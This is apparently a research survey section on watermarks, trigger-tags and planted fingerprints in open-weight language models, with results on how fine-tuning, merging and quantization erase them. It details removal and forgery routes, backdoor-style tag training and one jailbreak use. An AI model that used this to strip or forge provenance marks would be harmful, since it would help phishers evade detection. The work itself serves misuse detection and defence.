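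## Testing whether a text watermark survives later changes to the model

The detection rates in the previous section apply to models as their developers released them. Fine-tuning a model for harmful purposes changes its weights, which can weaken or erase a watermark. Durability is how well a watermark survives changes to the weights. Most watermarks survive compression, but few survive much fine-tuning of the whole model.

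### A standard test

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, proposed a test that several later papers have adapted. It has five steps:

1. **Mark the model.** The researchers made several copies of Llama 2 7B, each with a different watermark.
2. **Change it in ways that users ordinarily do.** From a survey of the literature and of popular models on Hugging Face, they chose quantization, pruning, merging and fine-tuning.
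3. **Generate text.** Each changed model read the first 50 tokens of 100 news articles and continued each one for 200 tokens.
4. **Run the detector at a fixed false-positive rate.** They used 5%.
5. **Check the quality of the text.** They measured its perplexity with a second model, Llama 3 8B.

The last step matters because a watermark has succeeded if it disappears only when the model stops writing sensible text. In an extreme example, Bakshi and colleagues replaced the layer that holds the OpenStamp watermark with an untrained one. After 800 million tokens of retraining, the model still had a perplexity of 352, compared with 15 before the replacement.

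The table gives the share of texts detected for three of the watermarks. "Web text" is a broad collection of web pages, and "maths" is a set of worked problems.

| Change to the marked model | Distilled green list | Random bias | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Pruning half the weights | 0.98–1.00 | Not tested | 0.91–0.97 |
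| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| LoRA on web text, 500 steps | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| LoRA on maths, 2,500 steps | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 500 steps | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

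Each entry is based on 100 texts, so a value near 0.5 has a margin of error of about ±0.1, and small differences could easily be due to chance. A detector that flagged texts at random would score 0.05. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that a 5% false-positive rate is too high for most practical uses, and say they chose it to suit the current strength of these watermarks.

Quantization and pruning do little damage because both are designed to keep the model's output as close as possible to the original. Bakshi and colleagues also found, at a stricter false-positive rate of 1%, that 4-bit quantization barely changed detection for any of the four watermarks they tried. This is encouraging because most of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues collected were quantized copies. However, if a model was fine-tuned before it was quantized, the fine-tuning may already have erased the watermark.

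Merging is more damaging. The random bias holds up best because the original model has no such bias, so merging only shrinks the added numbers. An equal merge by the method used here leaves them at about 71% of their size. This test is harsher than ordinary merging because outsiders would not normally have the unmarked original to merge with.

Full fine-tuning on web text is the worst case. The first 500 steps used at most about 8 million tokens, a twentieth of what Gu and colleagues used to distil a green list into the same model. The green-list model's perplexity fell from 6.6 to 5.7, so the text did not get worse.

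The researchers also tried confining the green list to weights that fine-tuning seemed to leave alone. This raised detection after 500 steps of full fine-tuning on maths from 0.75 to 0.87, but detection after fine-tuning on web text stayed at 0.34. It also raised the model's perplexity before fine-tuning from 6.6 to 9.1.

### Why detection falls fastest in the new domain

Fine-tuning teaches a model to predict new text, and that text normally has no watermark. At any point in the text, let *p*(*v*) be the probability that the model gives to token *v*, and *q*(*v*) the probability that *v* comes next in text like the training data. The gradient of the average training loss with respect to the token's logit is

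$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v}=p(v)-q(v)$$

Training therefore lowers the logit of any token that appears more often in the model's output than in the training data. In a watermarked model, these are mostly green tokens, so each step of training on ordinary text brings the model's use of them closer to that of ordinary writers. Xue and colleagues checked this explanation on Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning on ordinary text made the watermark almost undetectable, but fine-tuning on text with the same watermark preserved it.

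Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, derived a formula for the size of the loss. It applies to detectors that compare the likelihood of a text under the marked and original models, as OpenStamp's does. Let *d*(*v*) be the amount that the watermark adds to the logit of token *v*, and *r*(*v*) the amount that a later change adds. If *μ* is the average evidence per token before the change and *μ*′ the average after it, then

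$$\mu'-\mu=\operatorname{Cov}\big(d(X),r(X)\big)+\varepsilon,\qquad |\varepsilon|\le\tfrac18\,\operatorname{osc}(d)\,\operatorname{osc}(r)^2$$

where *X* is a token drawn from the marked model, and osc is the difference between the largest and smallest values over the vocabulary. A small change that has nothing to do with the watermark has a covariance near zero, which fits the mild effect of quantization. Fine-tuning on unmarked text lowers the same tokens that the watermark raises, so the covariance is negative. In tests on two models after LoRA fine-tuning, the covariance closely predicted the average loss of evidence.

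Training corrects the model's probabilities only in contexts that occur in the new data. Probabilities in other contexts also change, because they depend on the same weights, but usually less. This is why fine-tuning with LoRA on maths barely affected watermark detection in news text. When Gloaguen and colleagues had their maths-tuned models answer maths questions instead, none of the watermarks was durable.

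Other experiments show the same pattern. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned marked copies of Llama 2 7B to follow instructions, then tested them on news articles and on answers to instructions, at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Watermark | News articles | Answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list | 95% | 9% |
| GaussMark | 78% | 30% |
| Random bias | 97% | 71% |
| OpenStamp | 100% | 70% |

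Part of this gap could arise because the answers are predictable, and predictable text carries a weaker watermark in any model. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) provides a control for this. Before fine-tuning, the detector caught about 96% of maths texts from a marked Llama 3.1 8B, so predictability was not much of an obstacle. Fine-tuning on maths or German then cut detection to between 15% and 25% in the domain of the new data, and to between 28% and 40% in other domains.

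Xu and colleagues took a model with a watermark in several languages and trained it further in one of them. As with domains, the watermark faded most in the language used for that training. They suggest that developers could place a watermark in languages with little training data, which few users would fine-tune on. Such a watermark might help to identify a model, but it would not help to recognise a phishing email that the model wrote in English.

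This finding is the most troublesome one for catching misuse, because someone who fine-tunes a model on phishing emails will use it to write phishing emails, where the watermark is likely to be weakest. A durability test on news articles could miss this weakness. The main experiments in these papers used general text, maths, code, foreign languages and ordinary instructions. None trained a model to stop refusing requests or tested abliteration, so there is little direct evidence about the changes that matter most for detecting misuse.

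### Lighter training and larger samples

Whether a watermark survives further training depends heavily on how much of the model that training changes. Xu and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on Llama 2 7B, using a distilled green-list watermark. Their study included two methods of training on human preferences, DPO (direct preference optimization) and RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The table gives the p-values for detecting the watermark in the models' texts. Before the further training, the p-value was 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

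| Further training | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Instructions | 0.008 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Instructions, then DPO | 0.03 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Instructions, then RLHF | 0.04 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |

Every LoRA result except the one for general text falls below the paper's significance threshold of 0.001, but none of the full fine-tuning results do. The results for Llama 3 8B were similar. A hobbyist who adapts a model with LoRA on a modest set of instructions would therefore probably leave the watermark usable, at least in ordinary text.

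An investigator who has many texts from one source can also rely on a weaker watermark. For example, after the green-list model has had 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text, the detector catches 22% of its texts and wrongly flags 5% of others. Suppose the investigator has 50 texts from one account and decides to act if the detector flags at least eight. If the texts are independent, this would happen about 0.3% of the time for an account that did not use the model and about 89% of the time for one that did.

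Xu and colleagues also pooled texts to test whether a model as a whole carried the watermark. They measured how well the detector separated the model's texts from human ones. The watermark was still unmistakable after full fine-tuning on instructions (p-value about 10⁻⁴⁰⁸), but the p-value was 1 after full fine-tuning on general text. The test requires accuracy more than five percentage points above chance, so it would also give a p-value near 1 for a faint watermark that a larger sample might reveal.

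### Watermarks trained to last longer

#### More watermarked training data

One idea is to expose the model to far more watermarked text before release. Gloaguen and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, an old and very small model, using about 9 billion tokens. Their standard version used roughly 40 million, though step counts in the paper's appendix suggest about 150 million. They either distilled the watermark into an existing model or trained a new one from scratch on the watermarked teacher's probabilities. The table gives detection rates on general text at a false-positive rate of 1%.

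| Later full fine-tuning | Standard distillation | Long distillation | Watermarked from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Web text, 500 steps | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Web text, 2,500 steps | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Maths, 500 steps | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths, 2,500 steps | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The watermark survived maths fine-tuning best in the model trained from scratch, perhaps because that model had never learned to write without it. But further experiments suggested that the benefit of longer distillation levels off. The watermark was up to 10 percentage points more durable in models distilled for 20,000 steps than in those distilled for much longer. Training a large modern model this way would be expensive, and nobody knows whether results from GPT-2 would carry over to one.

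#### OpenMark

Xue and colleagues compared OpenMark, which they train to resist changes to the weights, with three versions of watermark distillation on Llama 3 8B. The table gives detection rates for news text. Each "best rival" figure is the highest rate among the three distillation versions.

| Change | OpenMark, 5% false positives | Best rival, 5% | OpenMark, 1% false positives | Best rival, 1% |
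|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Equal merge with original | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Maths, 300 steps | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Maths, 1,500 steps | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Code, 300 steps | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Code, 1,500 steps | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

OpenMark performed best in every row, but its advantage was small for code, and after 1,500 steps it missed five out of six texts at a 1% false-positive rate. It still worked reasonably well after 4-bit quantization, detecting 79% to 91% of texts at the same false-positive rate.

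#### Preparing for merges

Scharff and colleagues designed a version of watermark distillation specifically for merging. At every training step, it mixes the model in training with the unmarked original and asks the *mixture* to imitate the watermarked teacher. With *θ*₀ as the original weights, *θ* as the weights in training and *f*_w as the watermarking rule, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\alpha}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(f_w\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\,\Big\|\,p_{\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

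The share *α* is drawn at random between 0.1 and 1 each time, and only *θ* is updated, so the weights have to hold a watermark that still works after dilution. Before any merge, the method's watermark was no easier to detect than one from standard distillation (98.0% against 98.7% for English text). After merges by a common technique, it was detected in more of the texts than the standard one, by 25 percentage points on average and 51 in the best case.

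The researchers also tested merges that users would plausibly make, such as combining a maths version and a German version of the same marked model. Fine-tuning had weakened the watermark in both. With the new method, but not with standard distillation, the merged model always had a stronger watermark than either parent. Merging can therefore partly repair the damage from fine-tuning if all the parents descend from the marked model. In 93% of the settings they compared, merging with the unmarked original weakened the watermark more than a chain of such merges did, so developers can use a merge with the original as a quick and usually pessimistic test.

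#### OpenStamp and MarkTune

MarkTune and OpenStamp, the two newer designs, start with a stronger signal than most older ones. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned marked models on web text with LoRA and found that MarkTune's detection rate fell no faster than those of GaussMark and a distilled green list. Because it started higher, it was still substantial after 1,500 steps. In a similar test by Bakshi and colleagues, OpenStamp kept a stronger signal than the random bias, GaussMark and a distilled green list for 2,500 steps, although all four signals weakened.

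Shekhar and colleagues tested OpenStamp separately and got much lower detection rates. They detected between 85.6% and 94.8% of watermarked texts after 8-bit quantization or 30% pruning, but only 28.8% on one model and 11.6% on another after 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on web text. Their texts had only 64 tokens, less than a third of the usual length, and their detector flagged none of 500 unmarked texts, which suggests a false-positive rate below about 0.6%. Bakshi and colleagues had detected every text after 8-bit quantization using 200-token texts and a false-positive rate of 1%, so how robust the watermark appears can depend on the test conditions.

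### Which figures are comparable

Comparing watermarks is generally sound within one paper, where they go through the same changes and the same test, but seldom between papers. Gloaguen and colleagues detected 75% of green-list texts after 500 steps of full fine-tuning on maths, while Xue and colleagues detected 48% after only 300 steps on maths. Both used news text and a 5% false-positive rate, but their models and training set-ups differed. The size of a step also varies with how many texts the model processes at once.

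OpenMark's 0.70 therefore does not show whether it ranks above or below MarkTune or OpenStamp. Zhao and colleagues used LoRA, web text and a 1% false-positive rate, and Xue and colleagues did not include either design in their comparison. A fair ranking would need the same model, changes and false-positive rate for all three. It would also need text from the domain of the fine-tuning data, which most of the headline results leave out.

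### The limit on unremovable watermarks

A watermark can constrain only people who depend on the marked model for its quality. Christ and colleagues note at the start of their paper that someone who can train an equally good model without a watermark could ignore the marked one. The same is true of anyone who can download a comparable unmarked model from another developer.

For people with less knowledge, Christ and colleagues prove a positive result about their random bias. Let Δ be the list of secret numbers added to the output biases, one for each of the *n* tokens in the vocabulary, and *σ* their standard deviation. Suppose that someone then changes the biases by a further vector *u*. A detector with access to the weights subtracts the original biases and takes the inner product with Δ:

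$$(\Delta+u)\cdot\Delta=\lVert\Delta\rVert^2+u\cdot\Delta\approx n\sigma^2+u\cdot\Delta$$

If the person knows nothing about Δ, then *u*·Δ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of *σ*‖*u*‖. Erasing the watermark requires *u*·Δ to be close to −*nσ*². When *u* is as long as the watermark itself, about *σ*√*n*, that value is √*n* standard deviations from the average, or about 179 for a vocabulary of 32,000. Only a far longer *u* has a realistic chance of erasing the watermark, and such a large change would ruin the model. Christ and colleagues then prove that the watermark also remains detectable in text that is long and unpredictable enough.

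The proof depends on several assumptions, and some of them are hard to meet in practice.

The theorem assumes that someone trying to remove the watermark can do no better than guess that the original biases equal the released ones, with a normally distributed error on each. But popular open models usually have no output biases, so that person can infer that the original values were zero. For this reason, Gloaguen and colleagues do not consider the watermark durable on current models, although it did well in some of their tests.

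The theorem for text covers only changes to the output biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that someone who removed the watermark by changing other weights could learn from the resulting model how to remove it through the biases, but they leave the proof to future work. In the 2025 tests, 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text cut detection from 0.98 to 0.24, while perplexity improved from 7.5 to 7.1. This does not contradict the theorem, because fine-tuning changes other weights and also supplies new examples of human writing, a source of knowledge about good text that the theorem does not account for.

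The theorem's guarantee is stronger for long, varied text because it improves with the number of distinct tokens, but this improvement is slow when the watermark is weak. For *σ* = 0.3, Christ and colleagues calculate that a text needs about 125 distinct tokens for the guarantee to be meaningful. Most of the texts in their experiments had fewer than 100.

Their own experiments on OPT-6.7B tested a milder threat, random noise added to the biases. With noise as large as the watermark, detection stayed above 80% for *σ* of at least 0.6. With twice as much noise and *σ* = 1, the detector still found the watermark in at least half the texts, although the quality score fell to zero out of 100 (unmarked text scored about 60). Random noise is a weak substitute for fine-tuning because it does not push the model towards unmarked text.

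Shekhar and colleagues computed a guaranteed upper limit on the share of texts that OpenStamp's detector would miss after a given change to the model. The limit was 100% in every case, including quantization, where the detector actually caught most texts. For now, the evidence for durability comes from measurements of particular changes, and developers have no useful guarantee against untested ones.

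## Tags that appear only in harmful output

A trigger-tag is a mark that should appear only in a given kind of harmful output, such as phishing emails. Before releasing the weights, the developer trains the model to add the tag to such output, and anyone with the right detector can then look for it in suspicious text. A text watermark, by contrast, marks everything a model writes, so finding one doesn't show whether the text is harmful. Of the marks proposed for open-weight models, the trigger-tag comes closest to detecting misuse directly.

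The idea comes from backdoor attacks, in which someone secretly trains a model to behave differently when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Here the developer plants the backdoor, and requests for harmful text trigger it.

### How Paladin trains a tag

Pang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Paladin*, designed a trigger-tag for phishing emails and tested it on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They presented the work at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. The basic version trains on three sets of examples:

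- requests that contain the words "phishing email", each answered with a phishing email that carries the tag;
- requests for phishing emails that avoid those words, each answered with an untagged phishing email;
- ordinary requests, each answered with an ordinary email.

The phishing emails came from the 2024 study of criminal services by Lin and colleagues. The ordinary ones came mainly from about 500 marketing emails, which the researchers cleaned and expanded to 1,000 examples with GPT-4. The ordinary emails teach the model to leave out the tag unless the exact two-word phrase appears, so this version responds to that phrase rather than to harmful content.

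The researchers compared three training methods, each of which trains a LoRA add-on. The first is ordinary supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the example answers. The second is DPO, which uses pairs of answers to the same request. For a phishing request the preferred answer *y*⁺ has the tag and the rejected answer *y*⁻ lacks it, while for an ordinary request it is the other way round. The loss is

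$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where *x* is the request, *p*₀ the original model, *p*_θ the model in training and *σ* the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The factor *β* controls how closely the model stays to the original.

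The third method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes 12 answers to each request, a rule scores them by checking for the tag, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The researchers begin with a short round of supervised training because an untrained model would never produce the tag, so there would be nothing to reward.

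DPO and GRPO both penalise the model for drifting from the original. The penalty protects the quality of the model's writing and helps hide the tag. Pang and colleagues rely on concealment because they expect people who know about a defence to remove it.

### Invisible characters and statistical tags

The simpler of Paladin's two tags is a zero-width space, an invisible character placed after "Dear" or "Subject". A program can find it with a plain text search. Checking a test batch this way took less than a second, compared with five to seven and a half minutes for ChatSpamDetector, an existing method that asks a language model to judge each email.

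The other tag is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. The researchers find the places in a phishing email where the next token is least certain, shift the logits there in a fixed direction, and resample the tokens. They then train the model on the altered emails. Like OpenStamp's detector, Paladin's compares the text's probability under the tagged and original models, and it reports a tag if the resulting score is high. Checking a batch took between two and a half and six minutes, which removes most of the speed advantage over ChatSpamDetector.

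This score may also be unreliable as evidence of where an email came from. The tagged model was trained on phishing emails, so it could give a higher probability to any phishing email, including one that a person wrote. That would do no harm in a spam filter, but an investigator might wrongly conclude that the tagged model wrote the email. Tests on harmless emails cannot rule out this error.

### Paladin's own results

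The zero-width tag worked very well when requests contained the words "phishing email". With supervised training, the detector classified nearly all phishing and ordinary emails correctly. With GRPO and larger LoRA add-ons, it classified more than 90% of each correctly. Results with DPO were erratic. In one setting on Llama 2, the detector caught only 67% of phishing emails, and on Llama 3 it wrongly flagged more than 80% of ordinary ones.

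A user can ask for a phishing email without using the phrase "phishing email", for example by requesting a message from a bank that encourages the recipient to click a link. The table gives the share of phishing emails detected when requests avoided the phrase. Each range covers four sizes of LoRA add-on.

| Training method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.4–14% | 1–5% | 1–8% |
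| DPO | 44–92% | 82–99% | 35–43% |
| GRPO | 29–43% | 37–55% | 30–36% |

Supervised training almost entirely failed this test. Pang and colleagues attribute the failure to the training method, but the training data are a simpler explanation, since the second set of examples taught the model to leave reworded requests untagged. The Llama 3 models trained with DPO also tagged most ordinary emails, which makes their strong results less impressive.

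The researchers also trained versions of Llama 2 that did not depend on the phrase. For these versions, the detector caught 48–52% of phishing emails with the zero-width tag and 75–85% with the statistical one. The paper's abstract gives a detection rate above 90% in all scenarios, but only one of the four combinations of trigger and tag, the exact phrase with the zero-width tag, reached that rate.

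In two further experiments, the researchers simulated what a criminal service might do with the model. When they added jailbreak prompts, detection stayed between 82% and 100%. They also fine-tuned tagged models on 250 untagged phishing emails, using a small LoRA add-on. Detection then fell by more than 30% for the tag that combined an exact phrase with a zero-width tag, but changed little for the other three combinations. The fine-tuning experiment provides direct evidence about malicious fine-tuning, which the watermark studies in the previous section lack. The researchers attribute the good results partly to the limited resources they gave the attacker.

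### A second measurement

In *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs*, Aremu, Baser and colleagues (2026) rebuilt and retested two versions of Paladin. They also adapted Xu and colleagues' secret trigger, a method for identifying a model with a secret prompt, so that phishing requests activate it. Each cell gives the share of phishing emails flagged, then the share of harmless emails wrongly flagged.

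| Tag | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paladin, supervised, zero-width | 99% / 0% | 95% / 1% | 99% / 1% |
| Paladin, supervised, statistical | 61% / 4% | 91% / 17% | 79% / 15% |
| Paladin, GRPO, zero-width | 100% / 1% | 76% / 0% | 99% / 0% |
| Paladin, GRPO, statistical | 91% / 9% | 92% / 1% | 97% / 1% |
| Adapted secret trigger | 80% / 1% | 82% / 4% | 95% / 0% |

When neither the text nor the model had been altered, the tags caught between 61% and 100% of phishing emails, with false-positive rates from 0% to 17%. Each figure comes from 100 emails, so a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. The 17% rate came from the supervised statistical tag on Llama 3, so a mail service using that tag would flag about one in six harmless emails written by that model.

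Aremu and colleagues tested the zero-width tags on Paladin's explicit phishing requests and the statistical tags on its reworded requests. The high figures for zero-width tags therefore don't show how often those tags would appear when a user avoids the word "phishing".

In the same study, four ordinary text watermarks, switched on only for phishing requests, caught 88–100% of phishing emails and wrongly flagged at most 1% of harmless ones. But the experiment assumed that a perfect monitor decides when to switch the watermark on and that the developer keeps control of the software. An open release cannot guarantee that control.

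None of the tags they tested stayed reliable against someone who controls the text or the weights.

### Marking a whole class of harmful text

A broader trigger could avoid the dependence on one phrase. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, trained a green-list watermark into harmful text in general. Their loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{\text{harmful text}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_w(p_0)\,\|\,p_\theta\big)+\lambda\sum_{\text{ordinary text}}\sum_v\max\big(p_\theta(v)-p_0(v),\,0\big)$$

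The first part is the distillation loss described earlier, applied only to harmful text. The second part penalises any rise in a token's probability *v* on ordinary text, and is zero only when the model's probabilities there match the original's. *λ* sets the balance between the two parts.

They tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. It normally refuses harmful requests, so they used a jailbreak to make it answer 300 of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in 50% of the 200-token answers, and in fewer than 1% of answers to general requests. This suggests that a model can refuse harmful requests and still tag its harmful output when the refusals fail. Paladin's formulation, by contrast, starts from an uncensored model.

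A detector that catches half the texts is unreliable on a single email, but an investigator can pool results from several, as with a faded watermark. If the results are independent, the detector would flag at least three of ten emails about 95% of the time when the tagged model wrote them, and about once in 9,000 times when it did not. Emails from one campaign often share wording, though, so their results would not be fully independent. Like other green-list detectors, this one requires little enough computation for a mail service to run it.

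Two related designs suit models that a company runs itself. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce a special token when their output becomes harmful, so that the provider can block the answer. They do not consider the method applicable once users have the weights, because a user can take the harmful text even if the model flags it. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026), a secret key sets a direction in the model's internal activations, and training moves the activations for harmful answers towards that direction and those for harmless answers away from it. Reading this signal would require access to the model as well as the text, and the recipient of a phishing email has only the text.

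### Conditions for a working alarm

#### The model has to recognise harm

A trigger-tag can be no more accurate than the model's classification of output as harmful or harmless, and phishing is hard to classify. A genuine reminder about an overdue invoice and a fraudulent one can have the same wording. They differ in who sends them and where the payment or link leads, information the model often lacks. Companies also commission fake phishing emails to train their staff, and a correctly working tag would appear in those too.

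Aremu and colleagues caution against applying their phishing measurements to malicious code. Code would probably be harder to tag because it carries statistical patterns poorly and a stray zero-width space can stop a program from running.

#### Capable untagged models have to be scarce

Aremu and colleagues assumed that every open-weight model carries a tag at release, and they say this favours the defender. But untagged models are already public, so trigger-tags, like watermarks, would matter mainly for future models that are clearly better than those. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) predicts that blind spots would remain even if all the major providers agreed to watermark their models.

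#### A mail or messaging service has to run the detector

Finding a zero-width space takes almost no computation, but invisible characters also turn up for innocent reasons. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that users found some in ChatGPT's output in 2025, and that OpenAI described them as a by-product of training. A filter would therefore have to look for a distinctive pattern. Checking Paladin's statistical tag is too slow for bulk mail, and Pang and colleagues do not consider it viable at scale. On end-to-end encrypted services, the provider cannot read the messages, so the check would have to run on users' devices.

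*From Forensics to Ecosystems* points out that with most current watermarks, anyone who has the detector also has the key and can forge the mark. Someone could put a phishing tag into a competitor's newsletter to get it blocked. Sharing the detector widely also undermines the secrecy Paladin relies on.

Tags also raise privacy concerns, although a tag that is the same in every copy of a model cannot single out a user. *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) warns that if a hosted service gives each account its own key, an authority that keeps the detector and keys after an investigation could continue linking new texts to the same accounts. The paper therefore asks who may repeat such checks, for what purposes and for how long. The same questions apply to a mail service that scans private messages for tags.

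### Careless users and forensic evidence

Even an unreliable tag may catch people who do not know about it or do not bother to remove it. Many people who misuse a model probably download a ready-made copy or subscribe to a service without examining the weights. But one careful person can publish an untagged copy for everyone else to use. The tag would then catch only people using other versions, and their number would probably shrink as the untagged copy spread.

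The case for forensic use is stronger. Aremu and colleagues conclude that trigger-tags can serve as forensic or auditing signals but should not be the main defence. They would focus mainly on defences at mail servers, messaging platforms and company gateways, which can also check the sender's identity, the domain's reputation and the links in a message. A tag could be one more signal there, but it should not block mail by itself, because phishing is a small share of all email and even a 1% false-positive rate could make most alarms false.

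An investigator who already suspects a particular service has far fewer texts to check, and so can use a slow detector. Several tagged emails from that service would be good evidence that it runs a descendant of the tagged model, if the investigator can rule out forgery. If the emails have no tag, the service may still use that model, since its operator could have removed the tag or the requests may never have triggered it.

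## Identifying a model by a signature planted before release

A developer can train a fingerprint into a model before release. The fingerprint is usually a set of secret prompts, each paired with an answer that other models are unlikely to give. An investigator who suspects that a chatbot uses the model can send it these prompts. If the chatbot gives the paired answers, it probably runs the fingerprinted model or a descendant of it.

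### Planting pairs and testing for them

The developer chooses a trigger and a response, writes examples that contain both, and mixes them into ordinary training data. In *Mark Your LLM*, Xu and colleagues used "@@@" as the trigger and "I am llama" as the response. They planted the pair in one version of the model using web text in which the response followed the trigger as a separate sentence, and in another using instructions that contained the trigger, with answers that contained the response.

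To test a service, the investigator sends it prompts with the trigger and counts the planted answers. Suppose that an unmarked model would give a planted answer by accident 1% of the time, and that five of 50 prompts produce one. The binomial formula gives

$$P(X\ge 5)=\sum_{k=5}^{50}\binom{50}{k}\,0.01^{k}\,0.99^{50-k}\approx 0.00015$$

An unmarked model would average half a match in 50 prompts, so five matches are strong evidence of a mark. A marked model that gives the planted answer only 18% of the time will still produce five or more matches in about 96% of 50-prompt tests.

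The result depends on the accidental rate, which Xu and colleagues assumed rather than measured. If the true rate were 5%, five matches in 50 would have a p-value of 0.10, which is very weak evidence. A developer can estimate the rate by sending the same prompts to many unmarked models, including close relatives of the marked one. The formula also treats the prompts as independent, although 50 versions of one question may all succeed or fail together.

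A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the service may add its own instructions to every prompt or block prompts that look odd, and later training may have weakened the fingerprint.

### Why a planted pair can outlast a text watermark

Xu and colleagues further trained all the weights of marked models on general web text. The table compares the planted pair with a distilled green-list watermark. The watermark figures come from the pooled test described earlier, in which 50% accuracy is chance and only accuracy above 55% counts as evidence.

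| | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted pair: prompts that produced the response | 33% | 18% | 82.5% | 33.5% |
| Planted pair: p-value | 7 × 10⁻²¹¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁶²¹ | 1 × 10⁻²¹⁴ |
| Green list: detector accuracy | 98% | 53.4% | 98.5% | 53.4% |
| Green list: p-value | 9 × 10⁻⁶⁵² | 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁶⁶⁷ | 1 |

The p-values for the planted pair are based on about 200 prompts and an assumed accidental match rate of one in 10,000. That assumption favors the method, but even at a rate of one in 100, the weakest result (36 matches in 200) would have a p-value of about 10⁻³³.

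Fine-tuning removes a text watermark more easily than a planted response because it mainly changes a model's probabilities in contexts that occur in the new data. A text watermark affects almost every context, so training on almost any ordinary sentence weakens it. The planted response depends on a trigger that ordinary text hardly ever contains, so training never directly teaches the model to answer the trigger differently. The link between trigger and response still weakens, because it shares weights with everything else the model has learned. In these tests, the response rate fell by about half or more.

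Lighter training did less damage to the fingerprint. After full training on instructions, Llama 2 gave the planted response 33.5% of the time, no less often than before. Planting the fingerprint during training on web text lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks only slightly, by 0.5 percentage points for Llama 2 and 0.9 for Llama 3. However, each test carries some risk of exposing the trigger, and Xu and colleagues warn that once somebody discovers it, the trigger and response become easy to remove.

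### What different designs plant

A trigger has to be rare in ordinary text, but a service can screen out prompts that look too strange. Instructional Fingerprinting (2024) uses rare tokens inside a conversation template, paired with a fixed response. Chain & Hash (2024) uses ordinary questions and assigns each one a different answer word with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into an effectively random output. *CTCC* (2025) compares how natural the two kinds of prompt are by measuring their perplexity under Llama 3, where a lower value means more predictable text. The rare-token prompts had a perplexity of 1,048 and the ordinary questions 86, compared with 48 and 166 for two collections of normal instructions.

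CTCC fingerprints a model by training it to give a planted response when a user contradicts an earlier message. For example, the user might say that they dislike drinking water and then say that they drank three bottles today. The training set contained 500 such contradictions, 500 conversations that began the same way but continued consistently, and 1,000 ordinary conversations. The model also gave the planted response to contradictions that were not in the training set, so the developer can write new triggers if the old ones leak.

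But people sometimes contradict themselves. The researchers found no false responses in 200 natural conversations. They also argue that a contradiction would rarely fall in the right place, and put the chance at 2/(*i*(*i* − 1)) for a conversation with *i* user messages. For two messages, the length used in the main tests, the formula gives 1, meaning any contradiction would fall in the right place.

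Other designs plant fictional knowledge in the model. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained models on more than 300 stories about six invented people in two families. A tester supplies the first half of a story and measures how closely the model's continuation matches the second half. *PREE* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) edited a model's weights directly so that it answers "Virendale", a nonexistent town, when any of 100 questions about places follows a made-up introductory passage.

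*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) trained models to memorise 100 ordinary news texts. Its test compares the probability the model gives to each text with those it gives to slightly altered versions. Before any change to the model, the test recognised 97% to 100% of the texts at a 5% false-positive rate. It works only if the service running the model provides these probabilities.

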